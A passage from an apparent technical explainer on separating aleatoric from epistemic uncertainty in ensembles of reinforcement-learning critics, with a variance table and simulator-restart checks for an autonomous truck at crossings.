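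For the second check, the team makes a familiar scenario more random, for example by having some drivers toss a coin to decide whether to yield, and trains new critics on the same number of crossings. The aleatoric estimate should rise. The epistemic estimate should rise a little as well, because averages of noisier returns are less accurate. For critics that simply average independent returns of +10 and −10, the expected variances are:

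| Chance of collision | Crossings per critic | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 36 | 0.0036 |
| 30% | 100 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 84 | 0.0084 |

Increasing the noise more than doubles the epistemic variance, but collecting 100 times as much data divides it by 100. Neural networks won't match these figures, but the pattern is useful. If the critics' disagreement rises with the noise and stays high after the team adds data, it reflects randomness rather than missing knowledge.

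To find the cause, the team can train a second set of critics on complete recorded returns instead of learned targets. If the leakage disappears, the learned targets caused it. If it remains, the more likely causes are the step size, the network design or the way the critics share data.

With a simulator, unlike with photographs, the team can also restart a saved situation a thousand times and compare the actual returns with the critics' predictions, which can expose an error that all the critics share. On each restart, the simulator has to redraw whatever the truck can't observe, including hidden vehicles and other drivers' intentions, according to how likely each possibility is given what the truck does observe. Restarting from an exact copy would put a hidden car in the same place every time and make a blind corner look predictable.
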